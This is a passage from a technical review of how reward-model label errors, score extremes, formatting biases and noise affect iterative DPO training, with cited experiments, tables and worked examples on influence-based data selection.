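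They also tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as the average response. All six exceptions were on a Python programming benchmark. In the worst of them, choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

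Extreme scores matter more when more responses are sampled per prompt. The highest-scoring response comes from the top 1% of the score distribution for about 5% of prompts with five responses each, but for 47% with 64. An error confined to that 1% could therefore have little effect in a typical iterative DPO run but become serious in one with many more samples.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a related pattern in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers were often more spread out. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest-scored incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scored correct one at roughly this many responses:

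n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

When the means differ by 1, the formula gives about 3,000 responses if the standard deviations differ by 0.25, and about 7 if they differ by 0.5. It is unreliable for numbers as small as 7, and Yano and colleagues don't act on it below 32 responses. A wider spread also puts more incorrect answers at the bottom, so some max–min pairs would compare two incorrect answers.

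### Evidence that extreme scores are reliable

An earlier experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) generated ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a Python benchmark, and grouped them by reward score. The share of correct programs varied less between repeated runs in groups with high or low scores than in groups with middling scores. The same was true on two other programming benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks.

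A straight line through the scores explained 88.6% of the variation in correctness between groups (R² = 0.886) for all responses, 95.2% for only the best and worst response to each prompt, and 45.4% for only the best.

These figures don't show that individual errors are smaller at the extremes. Keeping only the best and worst responses spreads out the scores, which raises R² even if their errors stay the same. Keeping only the best narrows the spread and lowers R². Similarly, the extreme groups are consistent because a pass rate near 0% or 100% varies less between samples than one near 50%.

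Zhang, Shen and colleagues built this selection into PPO and called the method PF-PPO. Models trained with it solved a higher percentage of problems when the selection kept both good and bad responses.

| Responses used in training | HumanEval | LeetCode contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80.2 | 29.8 |
| Best only | 75.8 | 16.8 |
| Best and worst | 82.4 | 30.4 |
| Best and random | 82.9 | 33.0 |

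Using the best and worst responses instead of all of them solved about four more problems on HumanEval. Best-and-random did better than best-and-worst on both benchmarks despite its lower R² (0.922), so R² did not predict which would produce the better policy.

In one of their examples, the task was to convert a fraction to a decimal. An incorrect program got a high score even though it misplaced a bracket when combining two valid methods. A correct program got a low score, apparently because it packed several steps into one line and was harder to read.

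PF-PPO's reward models were trained on responses from the policy's starting point, on similar problems. That may be why their high scores were reliable on code, while some of the general-purpose models tested by Gui and colleagues failed there. The two sets of results also concern different comparisons. A max–min label is correct as long as the highest-scoring response is better than the lowest-scoring one, even if the reward model can't tell good responses from the best ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-quality responses, and a max–min pair does little to correct those.

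### What best-versus-worst data teaches

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies what a model learns from such pairs when every label is correct. The paper analyses a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. DPO applies the same loss to implicit rewards, so the analysis is also relevant to DPO.

They begin with a simplified version in which the chosen and rejected responses come from separate sets of N. When the policy can write very many different responses, their result implies that a response better than a fraction F of the policy's responses gets this score, up to a constant:

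score = (N − 1) · log( F / (1 − F) )

The ranking is right, but the margins depend on the responses' percentiles and on N rather than on how much better one response is. With N = 5, the margin between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 8.8, a preference probability of 99.98%, whether the first is far better or only slightly better. If the rejected response is instead a random one from the policy, the margin is 2.4, a probability of 91%.

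In practice, both responses come from the same set of N. Because the labels never conflict, a flexible model can keep lowering its loss by increasing the margins without limit. For models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned margins approach those of the simplified version as N grows.

A larger N makes each pair more informative but covers fewer kinds of comparison, because more of the pairs set the very best responses against the very worst. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 responses, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave a reward model the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the 8,192 pairs required generating only half as many responses. Best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs when the dataset was small, but the two performed similarly when it was large. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

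These results don't account for label errors, which would favour best-versus-worst pairs. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, 20% of best-versus-random pairs have wrong labels, compared with 8% of best-versus-worst pairs.

### From disagreement to error rates

If one of the two rankings of a pair is right, disagreement and error have an exact relationship. Let e1 be the labelling model's error rate on a set of pairs, e2 the checking model's error rate, d the rate at which they disagree, and c the rate at which both are wrong. When the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so these pairs contribute d to the sum of the error rates. Pairs that both models get wrong count once in e1 and once in e2. Therefore:

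e1 + e2 = d + 2c

For 1,000 max–min pairs from the example, the approximate counts are as follows.

| | Checking model right | Checking model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling model right | 785 | 135 |
| Labelling model wrong | 50 | 30 |

The labelling model is wrong on 80 pairs and the checking model on 165. They are both wrong on 30 pairs and disagree on the 185 pairs where only one is wrong. Adding the two models' errors counts each shared error twice, so 80 + 165 = 185 + 2 × 30.

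A reversal is a useful warning here, because 27% of the reversed pairs have wrong labels, compared with about 4% of the rest, though most of the reversed labels are still correct. Both models are equally accurate on random pairs, but the labelling model does better on these pairs because max–min selection picks those with wide margins under that model. If a checking model reverses a max–min pair by a small amount, the labelling model's wide margin is usually the better evidence. A more accurate checking model would change these proportions.

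Without human labels, a developer can observe how often two reward models disagree (d) but not how often both are wrong (c). Since c can't be negative, the average of the two error rates is at least d/2. For the T5 summarisation models, which disagreed on 22% of random pairs, the average is at least 11%. Disagreement alone gives no useful upper limit on the average, because both models can be wrong on many of the same pairs even when d is zero.

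Both models are also wrong on the same pair more often than they would be if their errors were independent. On random pairs in the example, each model is wrong 25% of the time, so independent errors would coincide on 6.3% of pairs. The actual rate is 8.3% because both models are more likely to be wrong when the responses are close in quality. Deng and colleagues' method for combining margins assumes that the sources are conditionally independent, so it can overstate how certain a label is even when the models share no particular bias.

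### Biases that reward models share

A shared bias makes this worse. Suppose the checking model also adds 4 points for the quirk in the earlier example. It then reverses almost none of the affected pairs. The overall reversal rate falls to about 14%, lower than the 18.5% without any quirk, but the share of wrong labels is still about 13%, up from 8%. A developer who monitored only reversals would conclude that the data had improved.

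Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found shared biases of this kind in real preference models. For each of several kinds of formatting, they made 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that only one had the formatting. The table gives the share of pairs in which each open model preferred the formatted version, with ties counting as half. A model unaffected by formatting would score 50%.

| Model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
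|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |

The first four models all favour bold text and lists. The pairwise model and Skywork-Critic can disagree on at most 4% of the bold-text pairs, so checking one against the other would almost never reveal the bias. Comparing Skywork-Critic with FsfairX would reveal an emoji bias much more easily, because they usually rank the emoji pairs in opposite order.

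The four models are all built on Llama 3 or 3.1, and OffsetBias is FsfairX fine-tuned to remove other biases, which strengthened its preference for lists. A shared base model doesn't fully explain this preference, because ArmoRM is also built on Llama 3 and is neutral on lists. ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately, which may help, though it still strongly favours bold text.

Max–min selection passes these preferences on to the policy. For about 59,000 prompts, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues paired the highest- and lowest-scored of five responses and trained on the pairs with DPO, once with each of four reward models. All four resulting policies used bold text and lists more often than the starting model, including the one whose reward model had trained on data with no bold text or lists.

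### Differences in values

These preferences are biases only if formatting shouldn't affect the ranking. In the human-labelled data that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues examined, people also tended to prefer answers with bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. Two readers can also rank the same answers differently without either being wrong, since someone looking for one fact may want headings and bullet points, while someone reading an explanation from start to finish may prefer a paragraph.

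The error identity doesn't apply in such cases. Suppose two groups of users disagree about 100 of 1,000 pairs, and each group has a reward model that predicts its preferences perfectly. The models disagree on 10% of the pairs, so the identity would imply that their error rates add up to at least 10%, but neither model makes any errors when judged by its own group's preferences.

Whether a label is wrong therefore depends on which preference the training is meant to capture. A label that follows the minority is an error if the aim is to please the majority. When the aim is to serve both groups, a single chosen response leaves out information the policy needs, such as who is asking.

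Repeated human labels can help separate the two cases. If the same people change their answers when they see a pair again, the responses are probably close or the question is unclear. If they answer consistently but differ from one another, the disagreement is more likely to reflect their values. Two reward models alone can't provide this evidence, because each reduces its labellers' judgements to a single score. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also point out that developers usually rely on a small group of labellers to represent many more users. Reward models trained on the same labellers' judgements can therefore agree on a preference that many users don't share.

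## What wrong and doubtful labels do to DPO training

Whatever makes a label wrong, it affects the policy through the DPO gradient, which determines how each training step changes the policy's parameters. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is:

−β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected) )

Here m is the labelled implicit margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down, and the weight σ(−m) determines how strongly it pushes.

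When training starts from the reference model, m is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong. Suppose the policy later ranks a pair correctly by an implicit margin of 2. If the label is correct, m is 2 and the weight falls to 0.12, because the policy has mostly learned this pair. If the label is reversed, m is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88, so the wrong label affects the update about seven times as strongly as the correct one would.

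Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weight could make the language model degenerate. But the weight is based on the assumption that when the policy and the label disagree, the policy needs correcting.

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong and the policy can't tell which, training settles where the effects of correct and wrong labels balance, at an implicit margin of log((1 − e)/e). This margin is 2.4 when 8% of labels are wrong, 1.4 when 20% are, and zero when half are. A large policy may also memorise individual pairs. When it memorises a wrongly labelled pair, it learns the reversed label, and the weight on that pair falls again.

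### Near-ties and reversals

A hard label records only which response won. If people would prefer one response 55% of the time, the ideal implicit margin is 0.2, but DPO treats the pair as though they always would. The table compares the push at the start of training under a hard label with the push that would match the true preference. A positive number means a push towards the better response.

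| Pair | Matching push | Push from the hard label |
|---|---|---|
| True margin 2, correct label | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| True margin 2, reversed label | 0.38 | −0.50 |
| True margin 0.2, correct label | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| True margin 0.2, reversed label | 0.05 | −0.50 |

The direction of the label matters most when one response is clearly better. On the near-tie, even the correct label pushes ten times as hard as it should, and reversing it only raises the error from 0.45 to 0.55.

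With human labels, much of this would average out. Over many similar near-ties, 55% of the labels would point one way and 45% the other, leaving an average push of 0.05, which is the right amount. A reward model's labels don't average out, because the higher-scoring response always becomes the chosen one. If a lead of 0.2 comes from a slight preference for headings, the response with headings is chosen in every such pair, and DPO trains on a 55% preference as if it were 100%.

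Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on sets of 2,000 pairs that differed in their margins. On UltraFeedback, a random set gave a win rate of 82.9%, judged by GPT-4. Pairs with Skywork margins near zero gave 73.3%, and those with the most negative margins gave 25.8%. Across their three fixed datasets, with either Skywork or implicit margins, the near-zero sets scored 3 to 10 points lower than random pairs, and the most negative sets scored 14 to 57 points lower.

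The smallest drop from pairs with negative margins was 14.5 points, for Skywork on the helpful-and-harmless dialogues. On the same data, pairs with the most negative implicit margins caused a 52-point drop. Skywork's negative margins there were probably a weaker sign of label errors, as one would expect from a reward model judging unfamiliar kinds of preference.

The training loss did not reveal the damage from reversed labels. It fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, but levelled off at a higher value on the near-zero pairs. Reversed labels can be consistent with one another, so the policy learns them easily. Near-ties are harder to fit, probably because the preferences in different pairs conflict.

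### Parameter shrinkage

Deng and colleagues use a simple model to explain why noisy labels weaken what a policy learns, an effect they call parameter shrinkage.

1. A response's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the outputs of a pre-trained model without its last layer. Training learns only the weights, and a set of true weights exists.
2. The label favours the better response with probability σ(true margin + ζ), where ζ is an error from outside the model. The proof needs errors that average zero and are small compared with the margin.
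3. Above zero, the sigmoid flattens as the margin grows. An error of +1 therefore adds less certainty than an error of −1 removes, and the average probability of a correct label falls.
4. At the true weights, the predicted preferences are now stronger than the labels support. The loss is lower with weights closer to zero, so training learns margins that are too small.

Suppose the true margin is 1, so the label has a 73.1% chance of being correct, and the error in the margin is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The probability is then σ(2) = 88.1% half the time and σ(0) = 50% the other half, which averages to 69.0%. That average corresponds to a margin of 0.80, and larger errors shrink this margin further.

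| Error added to a true margin of 1 | Average chance of a correct label | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| ±1 | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| ±2 | 61.1% | 0.45 |
| ±3 | 55.1% | 0.20 |

Errors of ±2 and ±3 break the condition in step 2, but for symmetric errors like these the shrinkage occurs at any size.

Shrinkage alone makes the policy favour better responses too weakly. With β at 0.1, a true margin of 1 should multiply the better response's relative probability by about 22,000, but a learned margin of 0.45 multiplies it by about 90. If every margin shrank by the same factor, the order of the responses would stay the same, and the effect would equal training with a higher β. The policy can learn that worse responses are better only if the errors are related to the responses' features, which the simple model rules out.

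The model also differs from iterative DPO in that it draws labels at random, with a probability that depends on the margin, whereas max–min selection always takes the higher-scoring response as chosen. Suppose the true margin is 1 and the error in the margin is normal with standard deviation 1. Max–min selection then chooses the better response 84% of the time, which corresponds to a learned margin of 1.67. The learned margin falls below the true one only when the standard deviation exceeds about 1.6, so moderate noise can leave the policy overconfident when it trains on hard labels.

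### Why selecting large margins can overshoot

Deng and colleagues argue that training on pairs with large observed margins causes "parameter inflation", which offsets the shrinkage. Errors rarely reverse the preferences in these pairs, and selecting for large margins favours pairs whose errors make the preference look stronger than it is.

In the example with errors of ±1, the observed margins are 2 and 0. Keeping only the pairs with the larger margin gives a learned margin of 2, twice the true value. With errors of ±2, it gives 3. Recovering the true margin of 1 in the first case would require about 61% of the kept pairs to have positive errors, and a developer who doesn't know the errors can't set that proportion. The two effects work in opposite directions but don't necessarily cancel.

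Max–min selection already favours large margins within each prompt, so it inflates margins somewhat even before a developer filters any pairs. Deng and colleagues also warn that when one set of weights ranks every pair as labelled, the learned margins can grow without limit, as in the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues. Training then needs regularisation or early stopping.

They also saw DPO training degrade 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat models when they used the 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the largest margins and a β of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, including stray code in advice on chopping vegetables. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell by more than 10 points. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses had dropped sharply, which the DPO loss permits.

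The gradient helps explain this. With β at 0.1, a pair's weight falls to 0.12 once the gap in log-probability relative to the reference reaches 20. At 0.01, the gap has to reach 200 for the same drop, so pairs keep changing the policy long after it has learned them. The low β contributed to the failure, so the experiment doesn't show that large margins alone would have caused it. In other runs at the same β, using responses from the Llama model itself, 3,000 selected pairs worked about as well as the full dataset of nearly 60,000.

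### Random flips and errors that depend on the response

Label noise can take several forms, and a single error rate does not distinguish them. With random flips, every pair has the same chance of a wrong label. With margin-dependent noise, near-ties get more wrong labels than clear cases. Errors can also depend on response features, such as length or formatting, or on the kind of prompt. In the literature on noisy labels, instance-dependent noise is any noise whose rate varies with the prompt and response.

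The effect of wrong labels depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. If 80 of 1,000 pairs (8%) have wrong labels because of random flips, about 92% of the labels are correct for every kind of pair, and the policy still learns the right preferences, only less strongly. If all 80 errors instead fall among 100 pairs in which the shorter answer is better, 80% of the labels in that group are wrong, and by the balance formula above the policy learns to prefer the longer answer there by a margin of 1.4.

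Reward model disagreement suggests that label noise is instance-dependent. Random flips would reverse labels at the same rate for all pairs, but reward models disagree more about close responses and about answers that differ in formatting. A frozen reward model also gives a response the same score every time, so rescoring a pair repeats any error. Disagreement misses the biases that both models share, and these are the errors most likely to teach the policy something false.

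### Experiments that add wrong labels

The best way to measure how much label noise harms DPO training is to start with labels that are correct by some standard and corrupt a known share of them. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) did this with models that are now old and small. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, and a "gold" reward model, a T5 with 11 billion, defined the correct labels. The researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt from the initial policy and grouped them at random into four pairs. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained with DPO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

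They compared three kinds of noise: random label flips, labels drawn with a probability that depends on the gold margin, and labels computed after adding a normally distributed error to each response's gold score. The third kind was meant to imitate an imperfect reward model.

The gold model also measured the trained policy's win rate against its starting version. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but at 50% the policy ended up worse than it started.

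At equal error rates, the three kinds of noise did about the same damage. This is surprising because two of them put most of their errors on near-ties, where choosing the worse response should do less harm. The similarity may be partly due to measuring by win rate, which counts a narrow loss and a large one equally.

Filtering out pairs with small margins improved results for both kinds of margin-dependent noise but not for random flips, which are as common among clear cases as among close ones. Raising β did not reduce the harm from noise, and raising the dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random) made results much worse.

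Gao and colleagues also collected published error rates for reward models, which ranged from 21% to 37% when measured against the labels in several datasets. Win rate begins to fall steeply near the top of that range. Max–min pairs should have fewer errors. In the invented example from the previous section, the quirk raised the share of wrong labels from 8% to about 13%. On the gentle part of Gao and colleagues' curve, that increase would lower the win rate by less than 5 points. This is only a rough guide, since their experiments contained no systematic bias of that kind.

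In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to recognise statements that express a given attitude, such as a "desire to remove safety precautions". They corrupted up to half the labels, in steps of 5 percentage points, using either random flips or margin-dependent noise, and measured how often the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs correctly.

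Accuracy depended on how differently the model represented the two kinds of statement. If the representations were far apart, accuracy stayed high until a large share of the labels were wrong, but if they were close, it soon began to fall almost linearly. At 50% noise, accuracy was no better than chance. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model separated the statements best and tolerated the most noise, while the 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both.

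Their theory assumes that the representations form two clusters and that training stops early, before the policy can memorise individual labels. As a rule of thumb, the number of pairs needed to keep accuracy high then grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the share of wrong labels. Going from 10% to 30% wrong labels quadruples the requirement, and going from 10% to 40% multiplies it by 16. More data can make up for random flips because they cancel out, but not for a reward model that consistently prefers the worse response in some group of pairs.

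Both studies find that a modest share of wrong labels does limited harm and that the harm grows quickly as the share approaches half. They can't establish what happens in iterative training. Im and Li studied only fixed datasets and measured how well the policy ranks responses, but a policy can rank well without writing good responses. Gao and colleagues evaluated the responses the policy wrote, but used only one batch of pairs per run.

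### Noise estimates for public datasets

Where real data falls on these curves depends on its error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated that rate for five public datasets using Cleanlab, an open-source library that looks for suspicious labels.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
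| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues treat each response separately, with its own label, so these figures are not shares of reversed pairs. In the three datasets with low estimates, every response has its own rating, such as a helpfulness score, but HH-RLHF and SHP contain only comparisons. A good response that lost to a better one looks mislabelled when judged alone, even though the comparison was correct. This probably explains much of the gap between the estimates.

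The estimate that nearly half of SHP's labels are errors is also hard to reconcile with the error rates that Gao and colleagues collected, in which a reward model disagreed with only 26.3% of those labels. The low estimates for other datasets may understate the errors. Cleanlab may miss a consistent bias, because labels that share it don't stand out from one another.

### From one round to the next

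In iterative DPO, wrong labels also affect the data for later rounds. In the previous section's example, 5% of responses contain an apology that the reward model overrates. With five responses per prompt, about 23% of prompts have some responses with an apology and some without, and for these prompts the apology usually decides which response is chosen. If training raises the share of responses with apologies to 30%, 83% of prompts have this mix in the next round. At 95% the figure is back to 23%, because most prompts have five apologetic responses. The error therefore affects the most labels while apologies are spreading, and by the time its effect fades, the policy apologises almost every time.

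The choice of reference model affects how much errors build up over rounds. Suppose the first round taught the policy to prefer a worse kind of response by an implicit margin of 2. If the reference stays fixed, another wrong label of the same kind has a weight of only 0.12 and a correct label has 0.88, so later rounds could undo the error quickly. If the reference is the latest policy, implicit margins restart at zero. Both labels then have a weight of 0.5, and a repeated error can push the policy as hard as it did in the first round. With either reference, later rounds may not supply correct labels, because a frozen reward model tends to repeat its mistakes. Training on all the pairs collected so far, as Dong and colleagues do, also keeps the first round's wrong labels in the training data.

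This account follows from the gradient and the selection rule, and measurements support parts of it. Eisenstein and colleagues saw such a habit spread during reinforcement learning, when their policies began writing lists. Pan and colleagues traced label errors through a single stage of reinforcement learning. They trained one reward model on noisy labels in the ordinary way and another with a method that excludes suspicious labels, then used each to train a policy. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave safe responses 72.7% of the time when trained with the ordinary reward model and 74.5% when trained with the other. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the figures were 21.7% and 26.8%. Errors in the reward model's training data therefore affected the policy, though the effect on HarmBench was small.

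Deng and colleagues report win rates and response lengths over three rounds of iterative DPO. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average response grew by 83% between the first and third rounds, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 17.6% to 29.0%. For the instruction-tuned version, length grew by 32% and the length-controlled win rate rose from 40.5% to 44.5%. A length bias that carried over would lengthen responses, but the longer answers may also have been better, and the DPO loss can itself encourage length. These figures don't separate the causes.

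A direct test of whether early label errors have lasting effects would reverse a known share of labels in the first round only, use correct labels afterwards, and compare the resulting policy with one trained on correct labels throughout. If the gap between the two policies closed by the third round, fresh pairs would have corrected the effects of the errors, but if it persisted or widened, those effects would have carried over through the policy's own responses. Comparing random flips with flips that favour longer responses would also show whether the effects of systematic errors last longer than those of random ones.

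## How redundant and harmful pairs are identified

Whether a preference pair is redundant or harmful depends on how the trained policy changes when a developer removes the pair. Reward model scores don't measure that change. In ordinary training data, they can show only which pairs are ambiguous, and nobody knows which pairs are wrong unless researchers have flipped the labels on purpose.

An ambiguous pair can be valuable. Suppose the chosen answer to "Why does bread rise?" is short and correct, while the rejected one is wrong but neatly divided by headings. A reward model that scores headings too highly may give this pair a negative margin, but training on the pair teaches the policy not to rely on headings. A pair with a wide margin under every reward model may be redundant, because the policy has already learned the same preference from hundreds of others.

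*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check the labels in public DPO datasets. The model scored the rejected response higher in a noticeable number of pairs, though less often in a code dataset. This kind of check can flag suspect pairs, but developers can only find out whether removing them helps by training a model without them.

The most direct way to test whether a pair is redundant or harmful is to train one policy on all the pairs and another on all but that one. Testing 60,000 pairs this way would take 60,001 training runs, and the effect of a single pair would be too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. Testing pairs one at a time would also be misleading, because when two pairs are nearly identical, a developer can safely remove either one but not both. Researchers therefore test whole groups of pairs or estimate the effect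 of each pair without retraining.

### Four training runs

To test a filter that keeps half of the data, a developer can train four policies from the same starting point, one each on all the pairs, the selected half, a random half and the discarded half. The table shows some possible results, with invented win rates against the starting policy. A policy that learned nothing useful would score 50%.

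| All pairs | Selected half | Random half | Discarded half | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | Half the data is redundant, and any half will do |
| 70% | 70% | 65% | 58% | The discarded pairs are redundant once the policy has the selected ones |
| 70% | 75% | 69% | 58% | The discarded pairs teach something alone but do harm when added to the selected ones |
| 70% | 75% | 69% | 42% | The discarded pairs are harmful even alone, probably because many labels are reversed |
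| 70% | 75% | 75% | 75% | Training on less data helped, but the choice of pairs did not matter |

The last row is a warning about unequal training. If every run makes two passes over its data, the run on all pairs makes twice as many updates as the runs on half of them. A policy that overtrains after a certain number of updates will do better when trained on any half. Giving every run the same number of updates removes this explanation, but the smaller sets then repeat each pair more often, which encourages memorisation. Comparing the policies at several points during training helps separate the two effects.

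The random half helps separate the filter's effect from the effect of using less data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection in online DPO and, as its title suggests, random selection can be a strong baseline. Small differences also need care because a 70% win rate on a benchmark with 805 prompts has a sampling error of about 3 points in either direction, before counting differences between training runs.

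Deng and colleagues covered part of this design by comparing sets of low-margin pairs with random ones. Showing that low-margin pairs also harm a policy trained on the whole dataset would require removing them and training on the rest. Their claim that a quarter of the pairs can be enough in iterative DPO, which the next section examines, needs the same comparison.

Measuring a filter's accuracy at picking good responses does not replace these runs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) used two scoring rules to build 4,000 pairs each from the same pool, then trained the same base model on each set with the same recipe. On a measure based on 16 attempts per problem, one resulting policy scored 0.758 and the other 0.596. A scoring rule affects DPO only through the pairs it produces, and a rule that selects good responses can still pair them badly.

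### Influence functions

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if a training example were given very slightly more weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It had previously been applied to models with at most 300 million.

For DPO, the developer needs a set of validation pairs with trusted labels. The calculation compares two directions of parameter change: the one that would lower the loss on the validation pairs, and the one in which a given training pair pushes. If they match, training on the pair should also improve the policy's preferences on the validation set. Writing d for the training pair's direction, ∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected), the simplest version is:

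influence = β² · σ(−m) · (v · d)

Here m is the labelled implicit margin, as in the previous section, and v is the average of σ(−m) · d over the validation pairs. The product v · d is positive when the directions of v and d agree and negative when they conflict. In a two-parameter model with v = (2, 1), some training pairs would score as follows, leaving out the constant β².

| Training pair | d | m | σ(−m) | Influence |
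|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the policy | (3, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| The same pair, already learned | (3, 0) | 2 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| The learned pair with its label reversed | (−3, 0) | −2 | 0.88 | −5.3 |
| Unrelated to the validation pairs | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |

Influence near zero can therefore mean that the policy has already learned the pair, which makes it redundant for now. It can also mean that the pair improves the policy on something the validation set does not cover, such as another language, in which case removing the pair could be a mistake.

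The full formula also includes the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. For a model with a billion parameters, this matrix has 10^18 entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out, as in the formula above. The version without it is often called gradient similarity. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on three tasks, and discusses errors in these approximations as one possible reason. An influence score is therefore a prediction that still needs to be confirmed by a training run.

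The choice of validation pairs determines what counts as harmful. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. Using validation pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and short, they found that influence scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection methods. To find labels flipped to favour flattery, they needed a different validation set, in which the chosen responses were helpful and objective.

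Human annotators reviewed 100 pairs that the method had flagged in the original labels and judged 47 of them to be mislabelled. Removing all 100 would have discarded about as many correctly labelled pairs as mislabelled ones.

### Why the most influential pairs may not be the best

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that the pairs with the highest influence were not the best training data. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and calculated each pair's influence on 3,000 validation pairs. They then divided the training pairs into thirds by influence, continued training on each third separately, and tracked the results on 300 test pairs.

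- On the low-influence third, the test loss rose and the average implicit margin fell below zero, so the policy came to prefer the rejected responses.
- On the middle third, the loss fell steadily and the margin rose.
- On the high-influence third, the margin kept rising, but the loss fell at first and then rose.

The average margin and the average loss can rise together because the DPO loss falls very little when an already large margin grows. Suppose two test pairs both start with a margin of 0, for an average loss of 0.69. If training moves one margin to 6 and the other to −2, so that the policy now ranks the second pair in the wrong order, the average margin rises to 2 and the average loss rises to 1.06.

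Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to validation labels that only roughly represent human preference. A pair can score highly because it matches errors in those labels, much as max–min selection can pick a response because of an error in its reward. They therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only pairs whose scores fall between a lower and an upper threshold.

The paper's mathematical argument is weaker than its experiment. It shows that noise in the validation labels makes the ranking less reliable, but this doesn't imply that middle-ranked pairs are better than top-ranked ones. With simple random noise, the highest-scoring pairs would still be the best on average. Another possible explanation is that influence predicts only the effect of a very small training step. High-influence pairs tend to move the model in similar directions, so training on one of them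 may help while training on a third of the dataset overshoots. The early fall in test loss is consistent with this explanation.

Pairs that the policy has already learned have an influence close to zero, so they also fall in the middle third. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count these as high-quality data. The pairs may be high quality, but some may also be redundant.

### Cheaper scores and their results

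Computing influence for 5,000 pairs with the 1-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on an H100 graphics processor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced influence with two scores that need no gradients and together take about five minutes.

The first score, LossDiff, is a pair's DPO loss under the current policy minus its loss under a second copy of the model trained on the validation pairs. A positive value means that learning the validation preferences also helped the model predict this pair's label. LossDiff's correlation with influence was 0.77 in one reported case. The second score is the pair's implicit reward margin, which requires no validation data. Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 on the Llama model but had fallen to 0.06 by the fifth epoch, probably because the model can learn little more from pairs with wide margins, however well their labels agree with the validation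 set.

Their selection rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps the pairs in the middle range of both scores. They tested it on 48,908 UltraFeedback pairs, with another 12,227 for validation. The AlpacaEval win rates below are for two larger models, each compared with itself before DPO, with 64% of the pairs selected.

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
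| 64% chosen by GPT-4's score gap | 81.1% | 63.8% |
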